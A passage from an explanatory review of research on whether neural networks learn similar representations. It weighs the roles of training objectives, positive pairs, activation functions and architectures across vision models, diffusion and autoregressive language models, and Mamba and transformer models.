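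A test with video compared two image networks, one trained on pairs of different frames from the same clip and the other on pairs of crops from a single frame. The first network's representation matched those of text networks better, but the second's matched DINOv2's better (0.144 against 0.132). DINOv2 was also trained on crops, so the match between two networks seems to depend on whether they were trained on similar pairs.

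Balestriero and LeCun also tested whether a rotation is the right way to map image representations to text representations. They fitted a rotation and an unrestricted linear map on one collection of captioned photographs, then used each to generate captions for another. On the first collection, the unrestricted map scored slightly higher than the rotation on a standard measure of caption quality (0.531 against 0.504). On the second, the rotation scored clearly higher (0.802 against 0.635). A rotation has less freedom to fit the peculiarities of one collection, so its better score on the second is some evidence that the two geometries are similar.

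### Pairs that show exactly the same scene

The theorem requires an optimum that is unique up to rotation. Li (2026), in *Same-State Pairs Make One JEPA Proof of the Platonic Representation Hypothesis Vacuous*, points out that the most natural kind of same-scene pair doesn't provide one. If both members of every pair show exactly the same scene, and each determines that scene completely, no pair links two different scenes. A network can then make the members of every pair agree perfectly whatever vector it assigns to each scene, so every whitened function of the scene has zero loss.

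An example with three equally common scenes and one output dimension shows this. One network codes the scenes as (1.22, −1.22, 0) and another as (0.71, 0.71, −1.41). Both codes have mean zero and variance one, and both are optimal. The only rotation or reflection possible in one dimension is a sign flip, and the mean squared difference between the codes is 2 with or without it, the largest value possible when the better sign is chosen. The first code puts the third scene halfway between the other two, while the second gives the first two scenes the same value.

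The pair graph's eigenvalues all equal 1, so there is no gap after the *k*-th. With 60 scenes and eight output dimensions, the set of optimal networks has 436 dimensions, and rotations of any one network account for only 28 of them. The exception is a network with one fewer output dimension than there are scenes, which has enough dimensions to represent every function of the scene.

Li doesn't dispute the theorem's algebra. The formal version allows pairs that link different but related scenes, and such pairs can produce a gap. But captions of one photograph describe the same scene, so the theorem's main premise fails in the case that motivated it. Balestriero and LeCun had noted that none of their own experiments meets the theorem's conditions exactly.

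The lower bound 2*k*(1 − ρ) still holds because its proof doesn't require a gap. It shows that representing the wording prevents agreement, but networks that ignore the wording can still disagree. In the three-scene example, both networks represent only the scene, so the bound is zero, yet they disagree as much as possible.

The experiments also support a ranking of the pairs, whether or not the theorem explains it. They varied the pairs while keeping the texts and the network fixed, and same-scene pairs gave the best agreement. Li accepts this ranking but considers the 42-fold saving too uncertain to count as quantitative support.

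Incomplete captions may be part of the explanation. "A dog on a beach" fits thousands of photographs, so a caption links scenes that a complete description would keep apart. Li proves that incomplete observations can have a gap in their eigenvalues, which makes the optimum for that kind of data unique up to rotation. The failure of the theorem's first assumption can therefore make its fourth hold. However, this result applies to each network's own data separately. Photographs and captions leave out different things, so the two optima could still differ.

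Another possibility is that the architecture or the training method determines which of many equally good solutions a network reaches. Ziyin and Chuang's *Proof of a perfect platonic representation hypothesis* gives an example with deep linear networks, which have no activation functions. Most optimal solutions for these networks have representations that don't match one another. Yet stochastic gradient descent, the standard training method, always leads to solutions whose representations do match, even when the networks differ in width, depth and training data. No comparable proof exists for the networks in Balestriero and LeCun's experiments, but the example shows that training on a loss with many optima doesn't have to produce many different representations.

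### A penalty that rewards nuisance

The experiments used SIGReg, which has a bell-shaped target distribution, instead of exact whitening, and this causes a separate problem. *Good Views Are Not Enough* (Xu, 2026) proved that SIGReg can make a network represent nuisance variation even when the positive pairs do not encourage this.

Xu's smallest example has two scenes, each with two possible observations. A network that ignores nuisance gives at most two different outputs, which match a bell curve poorly. A network that maps one scene's observations to 0.1 and 1.3 and the other's to −0.1 and −1.3 has four outputs and a better match. Separating the two observations of a scene raises the part of the loss that aligns pairs, but the better match lowers the rest of the loss by more. Its total loss is below 0.369, while every network that ignores nuisance has a loss above 0.417. The optimum isn't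 unique up to rotation either, because swapping the two outputs of one scene gives another optimum.

A second example combines the penalty with exact whitening in 512 dimensions. A network that represents only the scene has a total loss of 2.18, and one that represents only nuisance has a total loss of 1.27. But Xu chose an unusual world, in which two scenes make up half of the data and 511 others share the rest. The proof also guarantees only that nuisance accounts for more than 0.015% of the optimal representation's variance. The examples refute the general claim that same-scene pairs remove nuisance under SIGReg, but they don't show how much nuisance remains in practice. In the caption experiment, ρ was 0.80, which suggests that some remains, though limited data or training could also be the cause.

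*Platonic Reasoning* (2026) extends Balestriero and LeCun's approach by showing which kinds of pairs lead to the same representation. Its theorem still assumes a gap in the eigenvalues, so it doesn't cover Li's case.

Xu also tested whether agreement with the scene makes a representation more useful. In an artificial task, the next token depended partly on the scene but more on a nuisance feature. A joint-embedding network with exact whitening matched the scene much better than a next-token network did. But Xu then trained linear classifiers on 512 examples to predict the token from slightly noisy copies of each representation. Their average loss was 0.67 for the joint-embedding network and 0.39 for the next-token network. When the token depended only on the scene, the joint-embedding network did slightly better. So pairs that are poor for matching text with images can be the right ones for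 predicting text.

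## What does the architecture decide?

In Li's three-scene example, many networks reach the lowest possible loss, so something other than the loss must determine which one training produces. The case for architecture starts with this example, because a loss can determine the geometry by itself only if all its optima have the same geometry. Further evidence comes from activation functions, from untrained networks, and from single neurons, which CKA cannot assess.

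### Equal losses, different representations

*Understanding Contrastive Learning Requires Incorporating Inductive Biases* (Saunshi, Ash and colleagues, 2022) constructs a case in which the loss doesn't indicate how good a representation is. Each input is a list of numbers that are all +1 or −1, and the first few determine the label in a later task. To create positive pairs, the augmentation leaves those few alone and multiplies all the others, which are irrelevant to the label, by one random factor between 0 and 1. The factor never changes a sign, so the signs in every altered copy identify the original input, and different inputs never produce the same copy.

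Shuffling a network's representations can turn a useful optimum into a useless one. Suppose a network maps all copies of each input to one point, and we then randomly reassign those points among the inputs. If all inputs are equally common, the loss stays the same, because positive pairs still coincide and the set of points hasn't changed. But each input now has random neighbours, and a linear probe for the label does little better than guessing when there are far more inputs than dimensions. Saunshi and colleagues proved that such useless optima exist whenever different inputs share no copies and the labels are balanced.

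They then trained networks on this example. In a multilayer perceptron (MLP), every unit of one layer connects to every unit of the next.

| Representation | Contrastive loss | Accuracy on the later task (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Useful optimum, constructed by hand | 4.939 | 100 |
| Useless optimum, constructed by hand | 4.939 | 50 |
| MLP | 5.039 | 74.1 |
| MLP with weight decay | 5.040 | 89.5 |
| Linear network | 5.134 | 99.5 |

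The linear network had the highest loss but nearly perfect accuracy, while the more flexible MLP came closer to the minimum loss but was less accurate. Weight decay raised the MLP's accuracy by 15 points and barely changed its loss, so accuracy depends on the training method as well as the architecture.

Saunshi and colleagues found a similar pattern with photographs. On CIFAR-10, they trained a ResNet-18, a vision transformer and an MLP-Mixer, which applies fully connected layers to image patches. With SimCLR's full set of augmentations, the three architectures reached similar accuracy at similar losses. They differed more without random cropping. In the most extreme test, each image carried a few random-looking pixels that identified it and survived augmentation. The transformer and the MLP-Mixer used these pixels to reach a much lower loss than the ResNet, but their accuracy fell almost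 to chance. The ResNet did not use the pixels and classified well, although its loss stayed far from the minimum.

Useless solutions also exist under standard augmentations, and ordinary training of ordinary architectures avoids them. The similar results in that setting therefore don't show that architecture matters little in practice. Standard augmentations, too, leave different images with few altered copies in common. When Saunshi and colleagues trained a classifier to identify which of 5,000 images of the same class an altered photograph came from, it was right more than 99.5% of the time. They also found a representation with a low loss and poor accuracy under the full augmentations, by training a slightly modified ResNet to avoid the class labels.

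### A network finds only what it can express

A limited architecture can help because it rules out most of the training objective's optima. *A Theoretical Study of Inductive Biases in Contrastive Learning* (HaoChen and Ma, 2022) develops a theory of this effect, and a small version of one of its examples shows how it works.

Each input is a pair of numbers. The first is +1 for a cup and −1 for a shoe, and the second is +1 for red and −1 for blue. The four combinations are equally common. An augmentation fades the colour by multiplying the second number by a random factor τ, drawn uniformly between 0.5 and 1. A positive pair is two faded copies of the same input. The network has one output, with mean zero and variance one, and the loss is the average squared difference between the outputs for a positive pair.

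An unrestricted network can reach a loss of zero with several codes, all of which fit the positive pairs equally well. It can encode the object, or the sign of the colour number, which fading doesn't change. It can also put red cups and blue shoes at +1 and all other inputs at −1, in which case a probe could recover neither object nor colour.

A linear network can only compute $h = a x_1 + b x_2$, where $x_1$ is the object number and $x_2$ the faded colour number. It cannot take a sign, so any use of colour makes its output vary with the fading:

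$$\mathbb{E}\,(h-h^+)^2 = 2b^2\,\mathrm{Var}(\tau) = \frac{b^2}{24}$$

An output that depends only on the colour has a loss of 0.071 (variance one then requires *b*² = 12/7), while one that depends only on the object has zero loss. The optimum is therefore *b* = 0, and the network represents the object. In the earlier example with cups and shoes, the choice of pairs determined whether the network represented the object or the light. Here the pairs are compatible with either object or colour, and the architecture determines which one the network represents.

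HaoChen and Ma prove the general version for inputs with *d* such numbers, of which augmentation leaves *s* untouched. A linear network with *s* outputs always learns a representation from which a probe can read any one of the untouched numbers. An unrestricted network can have an optimum that is useless for this purpose even with $2^{d-1}$ outputs. If 5 of 20 numbers are untouched, 5 outputs are enough for a linear network, but an unrestricted one can still have a useless optimum with 524,288. With $2^s$ outputs, or 32 in this example, a single ReLU layer supports any classification based on the untouched numbers, including combinations that a linear network can't represent.

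HaoChen and Ma's broader theory concerns clusters of inputs that positive pairs rarely connect. There may be a huge number of these clusters, but a network can represent only the groupings that its architecture can compute. HaoChen and Ma tested a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and found that it could implement only a small number of clusters.

The restriction helps only if it suits the task. If the later task had been to pick out red cups and blue shoes, the linear network would have failed, because no linear function of the two numbers separates those objects from the rest. The theory also assumes that the network reaches the best solution available to its architecture, so it does not predict which solutions gradient descent tends to find.

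*The Loss Is Not Enough* extends the argument from what a probe can read to distances. It examines whether a network trained with InfoNCE recovers a sphere from observations that a fixed function generates from points on it. If the second member of a positive pair can land anywhere on the sphere, with nearby points more likely, every optimal network recovers the sphere up to rotation. If the pairs always share some coordinates, a distorted sphere has a lower loss than the true one, because slightly shrinking the coordinates that vary brings positive pairs closer together and barely affects how evenly the points spread.

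The experiments compared an MLP with encoders designed to undo the function that produced the observations. A score of 1 means that a linear map recovers the original points perfectly. With unrestricted pairs, the MLP scored at least 0.99 for all five functions. When pairs always shared one coordinate, it scored between 0.05 and 0.25 for four of them and 0.72 for the fifth. The designed encoders, which existed for four of the functions, still scored between 0.88 and 1. Because these encoders had most of the answer built in, their scores show how well a well-matched architecture could do and can't be assumed to hold for a ResNet.

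A more realistic test compared a ResNet-18, a vision transformer and an MLP of similar size on CIFAR-10. Linear probes did best on the ResNet and worst on the MLP, and the gap was wider when the augmentations left out cropping. As in Saunshi and colleagues' experiments, architecture mattered more when the positive pairs constrained the network less.

### Why tanh and ReLU networks keep different information

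Classification with labels constrains the geometry more than contrastive learning does, but a single component of the architecture can still change it. In *Task structure and nonlinearity jointly determine learned representational geometry*, Alleman, Lindsey and Fusi (2024) compared two activation functions, ReLU and tanh. ReLU is flat only for negative inputs, while tanh levels off in both directions, approaching −1 for large negative inputs and 1 for large positive ones.

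In the basic task, the inputs form four clusters with randomly placed centres, two for each label. Tanh and ReLU networks with one hidden layer both learned the labels. In the tanh networks, the hidden layer came to resemble the arrangement of the labels, with the two clusters for each label close together. The ReLU networks kept much more of the clusters' original arrangement. During training, groupings that the task did not require became easier to decode from the ReLU networks and harder to decode from the tanh networks.

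The reason lies in how gradient descent changes the weights **w** of one hidden neuron:

$$\Delta \mathbf{w} \propto \sum_i \varepsilon_i\, f'(\mathbf{w}^\top \mathbf{x}_i)\, \mathbf{x}_i$$

Here $\varepsilon_i$ is the network's error on input *i* times the neuron's output weight, and *f*′ is the slope of the activation function. Each input moves the weights towards or away from itself, and the slope scales the movement.

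A neuron that supports the first class, whose two clusters have centres $\mathbf{x}_1$ and $\mathbf{x}_2$, might start with weights that happen to give $\mathbf{w}^\top\mathbf{x}_1 = 2$ and $\mathbf{w}^\top\mathbf{x}_2 = -0.5$. With ReLU, the slope is 1 for the first cluster and 0 for the second, so only the first cluster changes the weights. The neuron's response to that cluster grows, and it becomes a detector for that cluster alone. With tanh, the slopes are 0.07 and 0.79, so the second cluster initially affects the weights about eleven times as much. The neuron comes to respond to both clusters and so represents the class.

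Alleman and colleagues tested this explanation with modified activation functions. A ReLU that stops rising at 1 has a flat region on each side, like tanh, but remains asymmetric around zero. Networks with this function behaved almost exactly like tanh networks. Shifting the ReLU so that it was linear around zero, without making it level off for large inputs, had only a modest effect. This supports the view that the representation follows the labels because the activation function levels off on both sides.

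The effect also depends on the task and the data. If the two clusters of each class sit at opposite corners of a square, a network with one hidden layer can't reproduce the arrangement of the labels with either tanh or ReLU. More noise in the training inputs made tanh networks behave more like ReLU networks. In networks with five or ten hidden layers, tanh again gave final representations closer to the labels, especially on a harder task. It also did so in a small convolutional network and a ResNet-18 trained on photographs, though the size of the difference varied.

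These experiments help explain why real networks differ in how close they come to neural collapse. The unconstrained features model has no activation function, so it can't predict that one network will keep differences within a class for longer than another. However, tanh and ReLU differ unusually strongly. GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU, also levels off only on the negative side, so we should expect much smaller differences between GELU and ReLU networks.

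### Directions that training barely changes

An architecture can also make a network nearly insensitive to some differences between inputs before training begins. *Geometric Inductive Biases of Deep Networks* (Movahedi, Orvieto and Moosavi-Dezfooli, 2024) demonstrates this with two classes that form circles, one inside the other, on a plane in a high-dimensional space. The other dimensions contain only noise. An MLP can learn to separate the circles whatever the plane's orientation, but a much larger ResNet-18 usually failed on new data when the orientation was random.

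To explain this, they measured how strongly a network's output *f* responds to small changes of the input in each direction:

$$G = \mathbb{E}\left[\nabla_x f\,(\nabla_x f)^\top\right]$$

Averaged over random starting weights and random inputs, an untrained MLP is equally sensitive to all directions, while untrained convolutional networks and vision transformers are far more sensitive to some directions than to others.

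The architecture can prevent a network from responding to a pattern, whatever the training objective. One example is a simplified convolutional network with a single layer of filters that wrap around the edges of the image, no activation function, and an output that averages over all positions. Each filter's average response is the sum of its weights times the average pixel value. A checkerboard of +1 and −1 has an average of zero, so the output doesn't respond to it for any choice of weights.

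Movahedi and colleagues proved that, for a wide network of this simple kind, *G* initially changes in proportion to *GSG*, where *S* describes how much the training inputs vary in each direction. If the inputs vary equally in two directions but the network is a hundred times less sensitive in one, its sensitivity there changes ten thousand times more slowly. The researchers also gave evidence that this early change doesn't depend on the labels.

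They conjecture that something similar holds for other architectures and throughout training, so that the network's response stays nearly fixed in the directions where it starts out insensitive. To test this, they labelled CIFAR-10 images by their position along one chosen direction. Convolutional networks and vision transformers could fit the training images for any direction, but their accuracy on new images fell as the direction's weight in *GSG* decreased. The networks seemed to memorise the training images using other directions.

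Under the conjecture, insensitive directions change slowly rather than not at all. Movahedi and colleagues removed the normalisation layers from the ResNets and transformers they tested on photographs, so the results may not hold exactly for standard versions. *G* describes the sensitivity of the output, not the distances between representations that CKA compares. Still, the experiments show that two architectures can learn different solutions from the same labels and loss.

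But training reshapes the geometry substantially. *How does training shape the Riemannian geometry of neural network representations?* (Zavatone-Veth, Yang et al., 2026) measures how much a network magnifies each small region of its input space. A layer that turned (*x*, *y*) into (3*x*, 2*y*), for instance, would magnify every area by six. In very wide fully connected networks with random weights, the magnification depends only on the length of the input vector, so it is unrelated to any task that doesn't depend on length. After training on classification, networks magnify regions near class boundaries the most.

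Zavatone-Veth and colleagues found this in small networks and in ResNet-34 networks trained on CIFAR-10, with either GELU or ReLU. They also found it with Barlow Twins, a joint-embedding objective, around the class boundaries learned by a probe. They saw no clear pattern with SimCLR, although they again used a ResNet, and suggest that ordinary distances are a poor measure there because SimCLR normalises its representations. These results favour the objective over the architecture as the explanation, but the researchers could examine only simple two-dimensional tasks and thin slices through the space of images.

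Architecture also affects how representations change from layer to layer. In *Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?* (2021), Raghu, Unterthiner and colleagues found that representations are more uniform across layers in a vision transformer than in a convolutional network. Attention lets a transformer combine information from the whole image in its early layers, and the transformer's skip connections carry features strongly from lower to higher layers. Layers at the same relative depth in the two architectures may therefore be at different stages of processing, which complicates comparisons such as the one by Shekhar and colleagues.

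### Networks that have learned nothing

If an untrained network already has a useful geometry, its objective can't be the cause. For example, one of Copetti and colleagues' graph networks classified most papers correctly with random weights. The most ambitious claims of this kind are about the resemblance between vision networks and the brain. In *Convolutional architectures are cortex-aligned de novo* (2025), Kazemian, Elmoznino and Bonner asked whether networks resemble visual cortex because of their training or their architecture. According to ScienceBlog's *Brain-Like AI Emerges Without Training Data in New Study*, they compared recordings from monkeys and humans with the responses of dozens of wide networks with random weights. Convolutional networks that changed the dimensionality of their signals in particular ways came close to the performance of classic pretrained models.

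Truzzi and Cusack (2020) had already concluded, in *Convolutional Neural Networks as a Model of Visual Activity in the Brain*, that architecture contributes more than learned weights to the similarity between AlexNet and the inferior temporal cortex (IT). *Cognitive Neural Architecture Search Reveals Hierarchical Entailment* used an evolutionary search to find convolutional architectures that resemble the brain. With random weights, these networks matched brain data better than pretrained classifiers did, both by regression and by RSA. But the search itself optimized for resemblance to the brain, so information from the brain data was stored in the architecture instead of the weights. These networks therefore aren't a clean example of architecture working without an objective.

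Other studies limit the claim to early visual areas, which respond to small parts of the image, as the first layers of a convolutional network do with any weights. *Neural responses in early, but not late, visual cortex are well predicted* reports this limit for convolutional networks with random weights. *Untrained CNNs Exceed Backpropagation in V1 Alignment at High Evaluation Resolution* (2026) used RSA to compare networks with human brain scans. An untrained network matched V1 better than a trained one did, but its correlation with the brain data was only 0.053. The study could not tell which network matched IT better, although the trained one classified 75% of test images correctly and the untrained one 10%, which is chance for ten classes.

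Passi (2025) found that brief training without labels, on a relatively small sample of images, strongly improved a random network's ability to predict human brain responses. Storrs, Kietzmann and colleagues, in *Diverse Deep Neural Networks All Predict Human IT Well*, compared nine architectures on 62 images of objects. Once trained, and with their features reweighted to fit the brain data, all nine predicted responses in IT well, so the differences between these architectures mattered little for high-level vision.

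A linear model fitted from network to brain can stretch some directions and ignore others. A wide random network can therefore score well because the required features are somewhere among its many units, even if its distances between images look nothing like the brain's. RSA without reweighting avoids this problem, so the tiny correlation at V1 is more relevant to geometry than a high score from a fitted model would be.

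### Why single neurons can carry meaning

Linear CKA, Procrustes distance and RSA with Euclidean distances all ignore rotation, so they can't detect whether an architecture aligns features with individual neurons. Suppose one network has a neuron for cats and another for cars. It represents a cat as (1, 0), a car as (0, 1), and a picture of both as (1, 1). Rotating this representation by 45 degrees gives about (0.71, 0.71), (−0.71, 0.71) and (0, 1.41). All distances stay the same, and CKA between the two versions is 1. But the second neuron now responds equally to a cat and a car, so a researcher who looked at it alone would find two unrelated meanings.

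A purely linear network has no reason to prefer one version to the other. If *z* is a layer's representation and *Q* a rotation, the next layer can undo the rotation by changing its weights from *W* to $WQ^\top$:

$$W z = (WQ^\top)(Qz)$$

An activation function that acts on each neuron separately breaks this symmetry. Applying ReLU to (1, −1) gives (1, 0). If we first rotate (1, −1) by 45 degrees, we get (1.41, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back returns (1, −1). The results differ, so the next layer can no longer undo the rotation just by rotating back.

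The axes now have a special role because a network can apply a threshold to each neuron, but not directly to a direction that mixes several neurons. For example, it can keep one neuron silent unless the image contains a cat. This difference favors placing useful distinctions along single neurons during training. The objective and the data, rather than the activation function, determine which distinctions are useful and so whether a cat neuron would help.

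In *Tracing the origins of privileged axes in artificial neural networks*, Srivastava, Williams and colleagues (2025) tested whether some axes work better than others. They trained 180 convolutional networks of two designs to classify CIFAR-10 images. An extra term in the loss pushed the neurons of one layer either towards or away from those of a reference network. For every layer they tested, the networks pushed towards the reference classified more accurately than those pushed away, and the difference was larger in deeper layers.

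This fits the idea that activation functions favour particular axes, but it isn't conclusive. The similarity measure in the extra term reflects both the representation as a whole and its individual neurons, so pushing a network away from a successful reference might damage its overall geometry as well as its alignment with neurons. A stronger test would keep all distances between the inputs' representations fixed and change only the alignment with neurons.

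### An image network with readable neurons

Cammarata's October 2026 essay for the interpretability company Goodfire, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, makes a much stronger claim about architecture and single neurons. It concerns InceptionV1, an older convolutional network that researchers had studied closely for years. Many of its neurons seemed polysemantic, meaning they responded to several unrelated things. The best-known example responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers had found almost no easily interpretable neurons in the last layer.

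The usual explanation was superposition, the hypothesis that a network has more concepts to represent than neurons, so it stores them as overlapping directions and a single neuron takes part in many of them. Anthropic's researchers relied on this hypothesis in their Transformer Circuits Thread study of the language model Claude 3 Sonnet. If it is right, looking at neurons one by one will mislead researchers, and they need a second model to separate the concepts.

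Cammarata argues that superposition is the wrong explanation for InceptionV1's hard-to-interpret neurons and that the problem was mostly architectural. The essay reports that ordinary architectural improvements, introduced to help deep layers learn, made 99 to 100% of the last layer's neurons easy to interpret without changing the network's size or training data. Cammarata also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes and found them all broadly readable. In smaller networks, one neuron covered many kinds of car, while in larger ones, separate neurons responded to specific kinds. Under superposition, one would instead expect a network short of neurons to combine unrelated things in the same neuron.

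When Cammarata retrained the original design, its deep layers were still hard to read. This suggests that the improvement came at least partly from the architecture, not only from better tools for examining neurons. Cammarata also followed the least readable neurons through training and found that they grew into neighbouring concepts rather than random ones. The essay calls this recursive generalisation. In one language model, for example, a neuron for the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and later "do it yourself".

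Cammarata rightly presents all this as a working hypothesis. Judgements of how easy a neuron is to interpret can be noisy, as Mahner and colleagues found. A neuron's strongest responses can also look coherent when its weaker ones don't. And because the architectural changes help deep layers learn, the cleaner neurons may result from better optimisation, which other changes to training might also achieve.

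Even if the figure of 99 to 100% is correct, it doesn't show that architecture matters more than the objective for the distances between inputs. A network could gain readable neurons through a rotation that leaves every distance unchanged, or its geometry could change as well. Comparing the original and improved networks with both CKA and a neuron-by-neuron measure would distinguish these possibilities. Repeating the comparison with a contrastive or reconstruction objective would show whether the same architectural changes make neurons readable regardless of the objective.

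The essay extends the claim to language models, where the evidence for an effect of architecture is weaker. In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of the units examined have one main job, counting a neuron's positive and negative responses as separate units. Another 7% have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% remain unexplained. In 2023, an OpenAI project that Cammarata had started found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable, by its most generous measure. But the two estimates used different models, tools and criteria, so the difference can't be attributed to architecture alone.

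## Does the same hold for language models?

Vision researchers can compare networks that learned from labels, captions, altered views or hidden patches, and that use convolution or attention. Nearly all large language models, by contrast, are transformers trained by next-token prediction, so comparing them can't show whether the architecture or the training objective makes their representations alike. The evidence comes from a few models that differ from this standard combination in one respect.

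Even these comparisons rarely separate the effects of objective and architecture, because changing a language model's objective usually changes its attention pattern too. A network that predicts the next token must not have access to that token, so it can attend only to the tokens before it, while a network that restores hidden tokens can attend in both directions.

### One transformer, several objectives

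Voita, Sennrich and Titov ran an early controlled test in their 2019 paper *The Bottom-up Evolution of Representations in the Transformer*. They trained the same kind of transformer to translate, to predict the next token, or to recover masked tokens as BERT does, and tracked how each token's representation changed from layer to layer. In the next-token model, the representation gradually lost information about the current token and gained information about the next one. In the masked model, the representation first lost information about the token's identity as it took in context, then regained it near the top layers, where the model has to predict the token. The translation model's representations changed least.

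*Seq vs Seq* (Weller et al., 2025) extends this kind of comparison to 1 billion weights with Ettin, a family of paired encoders and decoders. The encoders are trained to restore hidden tokens and the decoders to predict the next token, using the same data and nearly the same design. The encoders did better at classification and retrieval, and the decoders did better at generating text. Further training with the other objective did not close the gap. These results measure performance rather than distances, but they fit Balestriero and LeCun's finding that changing the objective on the same texts changes how well a text network matches vision models.

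### Language models that learn by diffusion

A diffusion language model learns to restore a text from which a random share *t* of the tokens is missing. A common form of the loss is

$$L = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\frac{1}{t}\sum_{i \in M}\log p(x_i \mid \tilde{x})\Big]$$

where *M* is the set of hidden positions and $\tilde{x}$ is the text with its gaps. This is BERT's objective with a varying number of gaps. To write a text, the model starts with nothing but gaps and fills them in over several steps.

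*A Comparative analysis of Layer-wise Representational Capacity in AR and Diffusion LLMs* (Goel, Garrepalli and colleagues, 2026) compares three models with 7 to 8 billion weights. LLaDA was trained by diffusion from the start, Qwen2.5 by next-token prediction, and Dream by diffusion starting from Qwen2.5's weights. For each token, the researchers computed the cosine similarity between its representations in consecutive layers. In LLaDA, this similarity stayed above 0.95 from layer 1 to layer 13, then fell, and was lowest in layers 24 to 31. Qwen2.5 and Dream had no such plateau. In both, the similarity between consecutive layers dipped as early as layers 2 to 6, and the two models' values stayed close to each other across all layers.

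Neighbouring tokens also had more similar representations in LLaDA, with cosine similarities above 0.9 in the first 16 layers. In the other two models, the representation changed substantially from one token to the next at every depth.

A layer can make an important change even when the cosine is high. Suppose two tokens have the representations (10, 1) and (10, −1), and a layer changes the first to match the second. The cosine between the first token's old and new representations is 0.98, although the layer has erased the only difference between the tokens. Goel and colleagues therefore also removed the layers with the highest cosines, but never two adjacent layers, and measured how much accuracy remained. The table gives the results on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, as a percentage of each model's original accuracy.

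| Model | 2 layers removed | 4 layers removed | 6 layers removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA, instruction-tuned | 95 | 94 | 94 |
| Qwen2.5, instruction-tuned | 82 | 42 | 6 |
| Dream, base version | 101 | 68 | 22 |
| Dream, instruction-tuned | 91 | 18 | 4 |

LLaDA's early layers seem to be largely redundant. It is less certain that diffusion is the reason, because LLaDA is the only model of its kind in the comparison and its training data also differs from Qwen2.5's. *Autoregressive vs. Masked Diffusion Language Models (2026)* compares a small diffusion model with a small next-token model that has the same data, dimensions and training steps, but it reports on learning curves and generated text, not geometry. Of 1,000 texts from the diffusion model, 93.4% had unique openings, compared with 3.3% for the next-token model.

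### What later training changes

Dream also offers evidence on whether a new objective can reshape a trained model. After diffusion training, its layer profile still resembled Qwen2.5's, which Goel and colleagues attribute to its starting weights. They also see signs of partial change. With four layers removed, the base version of Dream kept 50 to 80% of its accuracy on four tests, while Qwen2.5 kept 37 to 47%. But this Qwen2.5 had been instruction-tuned, meaning trained on examples of requests and good answers. The instruction-tuned version of Dream kept only 18 to 37%, so Dream's advantage disappears when both models are instruction-tuned.

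Removing layers reduces accuracy much more in one version of Dream than in the other, which suggests that instruction tuning changes how computation is distributed across the layers. This is indirect evidence about geometry, however, because the researchers measured accuracy rather than the representations themselves.

Melody Zixuan Li and colleagues studied geometry more directly in *Tracing the representation geometry of language models from pretraining to post-training*. One of their measures was the effective rank, which estimates how many directions a cloud of points really uses. If $\sigma_i$ are the singular values of the matrix of representations, which grow with the spread in each direction, then

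$$\text{effective rank} = \exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \log p_i\Big), \qquad p_i = \frac{\sigma_i}{\sum_j \sigma_j}$$

Two equal singular values give an effective rank of 2, while values of 9 and 1 give 1.38. Training on instructions or on human preferences between answers tended to raise the effective rank. Reinforcement learning that rewards verifiably correct answers tended to lower it, and the models' answers became less varied.

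Fine-tuning changes the geometry, and different kinds of fine-tuning can change it in opposite ways. But effective rank describes only the shape of the cloud of representations, so a model could flatten that cloud considerably and still keep nearly all of each input's neighbours.

### Transformers and state-space models

The best-known alternative to the transformer is Mamba, a state-space model. It has no attention. Like a recurrent network, it carries a state of fixed size from token to token:

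$$h_t = a(x_t) \circ h_{t-1} + b(x_t)$$

Here $x_t$ is the input at position *t*, and ∘ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The factor $a(x_t)$ determines how much of the old state remains, and $b(x_t)$ is what the new token adds. Mamba models are trained on next-token prediction, and the early ones were trained on the Pile, with the same text and tokens as the Pythia transformers. Comparing the two therefore comes close to isolating the effect of architecture.

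Wang, Ge and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Universality*, compared a Pythia model with 160 million weights and a Mamba model with 130 million. Single neurons had almost no counterparts across the two, so they used sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a representation *x* as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary:

$$f_i = \mathrm{ReLU}(w_i^\top x + b_i), \qquad \hat{x} = \sum_i f_i\, v_i$$

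Training makes $\hat{x}$ match *x* while a penalty keeps most of the $f_i$ at zero. For each Pythia feature, Wang and colleagues looked for the Mamba feature whose activity correlated with it most strongly over a million tokens. The average correlation was 0.74. It was 0.76 when they compared Pythia with a second Pythia model that had a different random start, and 0.81 when they compared two autoencoders trained on the same Pythia model. The average correlation was 0.02 lower between architectures than between Pythia models with different random starts.

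The true drop in similarity from changing the architecture is probably somewhat larger. Mamba has 24 layers and Pythia 12, so each Pythia feature had twice as many candidates in Mamba as in the second Pythia, and the best match from a larger pool tends to be closer. The closest matches were also mostly simple features that respond to one particular token, while features for more complex themes matched less well. Still, a feature in Pythia's layer *l* usually matched one near layer 2*l* of Mamba, at the same relative depth. Nagaraj (2026), in *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers*, also found no systematic divergence between the features of a small Mamba and an even smaller Pythia, but calls this support preliminary.

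Language models can have matching features even when their token representations form clouds of very different shape. In *Global Divergence, Local Convergence*, Ben-Artzy and Schwartz (2026) measured about 500,000 token representations per layer. In the transformers Pythia and Falcon, a single direction accounts for a disproportionate share of the variance. In Mamba and FalconMamba, the variance is spread much more evenly, and the effective rank is higher in all but the final layers. The most direct evidence that attention causes this difference comes from Jamba2, a hybrid model. The dominant direction's share of the variance rises after each attention layer and falls over the Mamba layers that follow, even though all the layers were trained with the same objective and data.

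The dominant direction doesn't seem to encode much factual information. Ben-Artzy and Schwartz trained linear probes to recover facts such as a person's occupation. Removing the leading directions reduced the probes' accuracy about equally in both architectures, and accuracy was also similar between the two when the probes were limited to a few dimensions.

To compare the arrangements, they first rescaled each model's representations so that every direction had the same variance over general text. Without this step, CKA mostly reflects the directions with the most variance. After rescaling, the similarity between Pythia and Mamba was low on general text but much higher among sentences that express a single relation. Sample size may explain part of the difference. Two unrelated sets of points with variance spread evenly over 2,048 dimensions have an expected CKA of about 0.17 on 10,000 tokens,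 the number used for general text. With 1,000 facts, the expected CKA would be 0.67.

The mutual nearest-neighbour score largely avoids this problem, since its chance level with ten neighbours among 10,000 tokens is 0.001. The score was high between Pythia and Mamba at corresponding depths. Some of this agreement may be trivial, because two occurrences of the same word can be neighbours in both models for that reason alone. Pythia reached this level of agreement after about 4% of its training, whereas the overall shape of its cloud settled only after about 25%.

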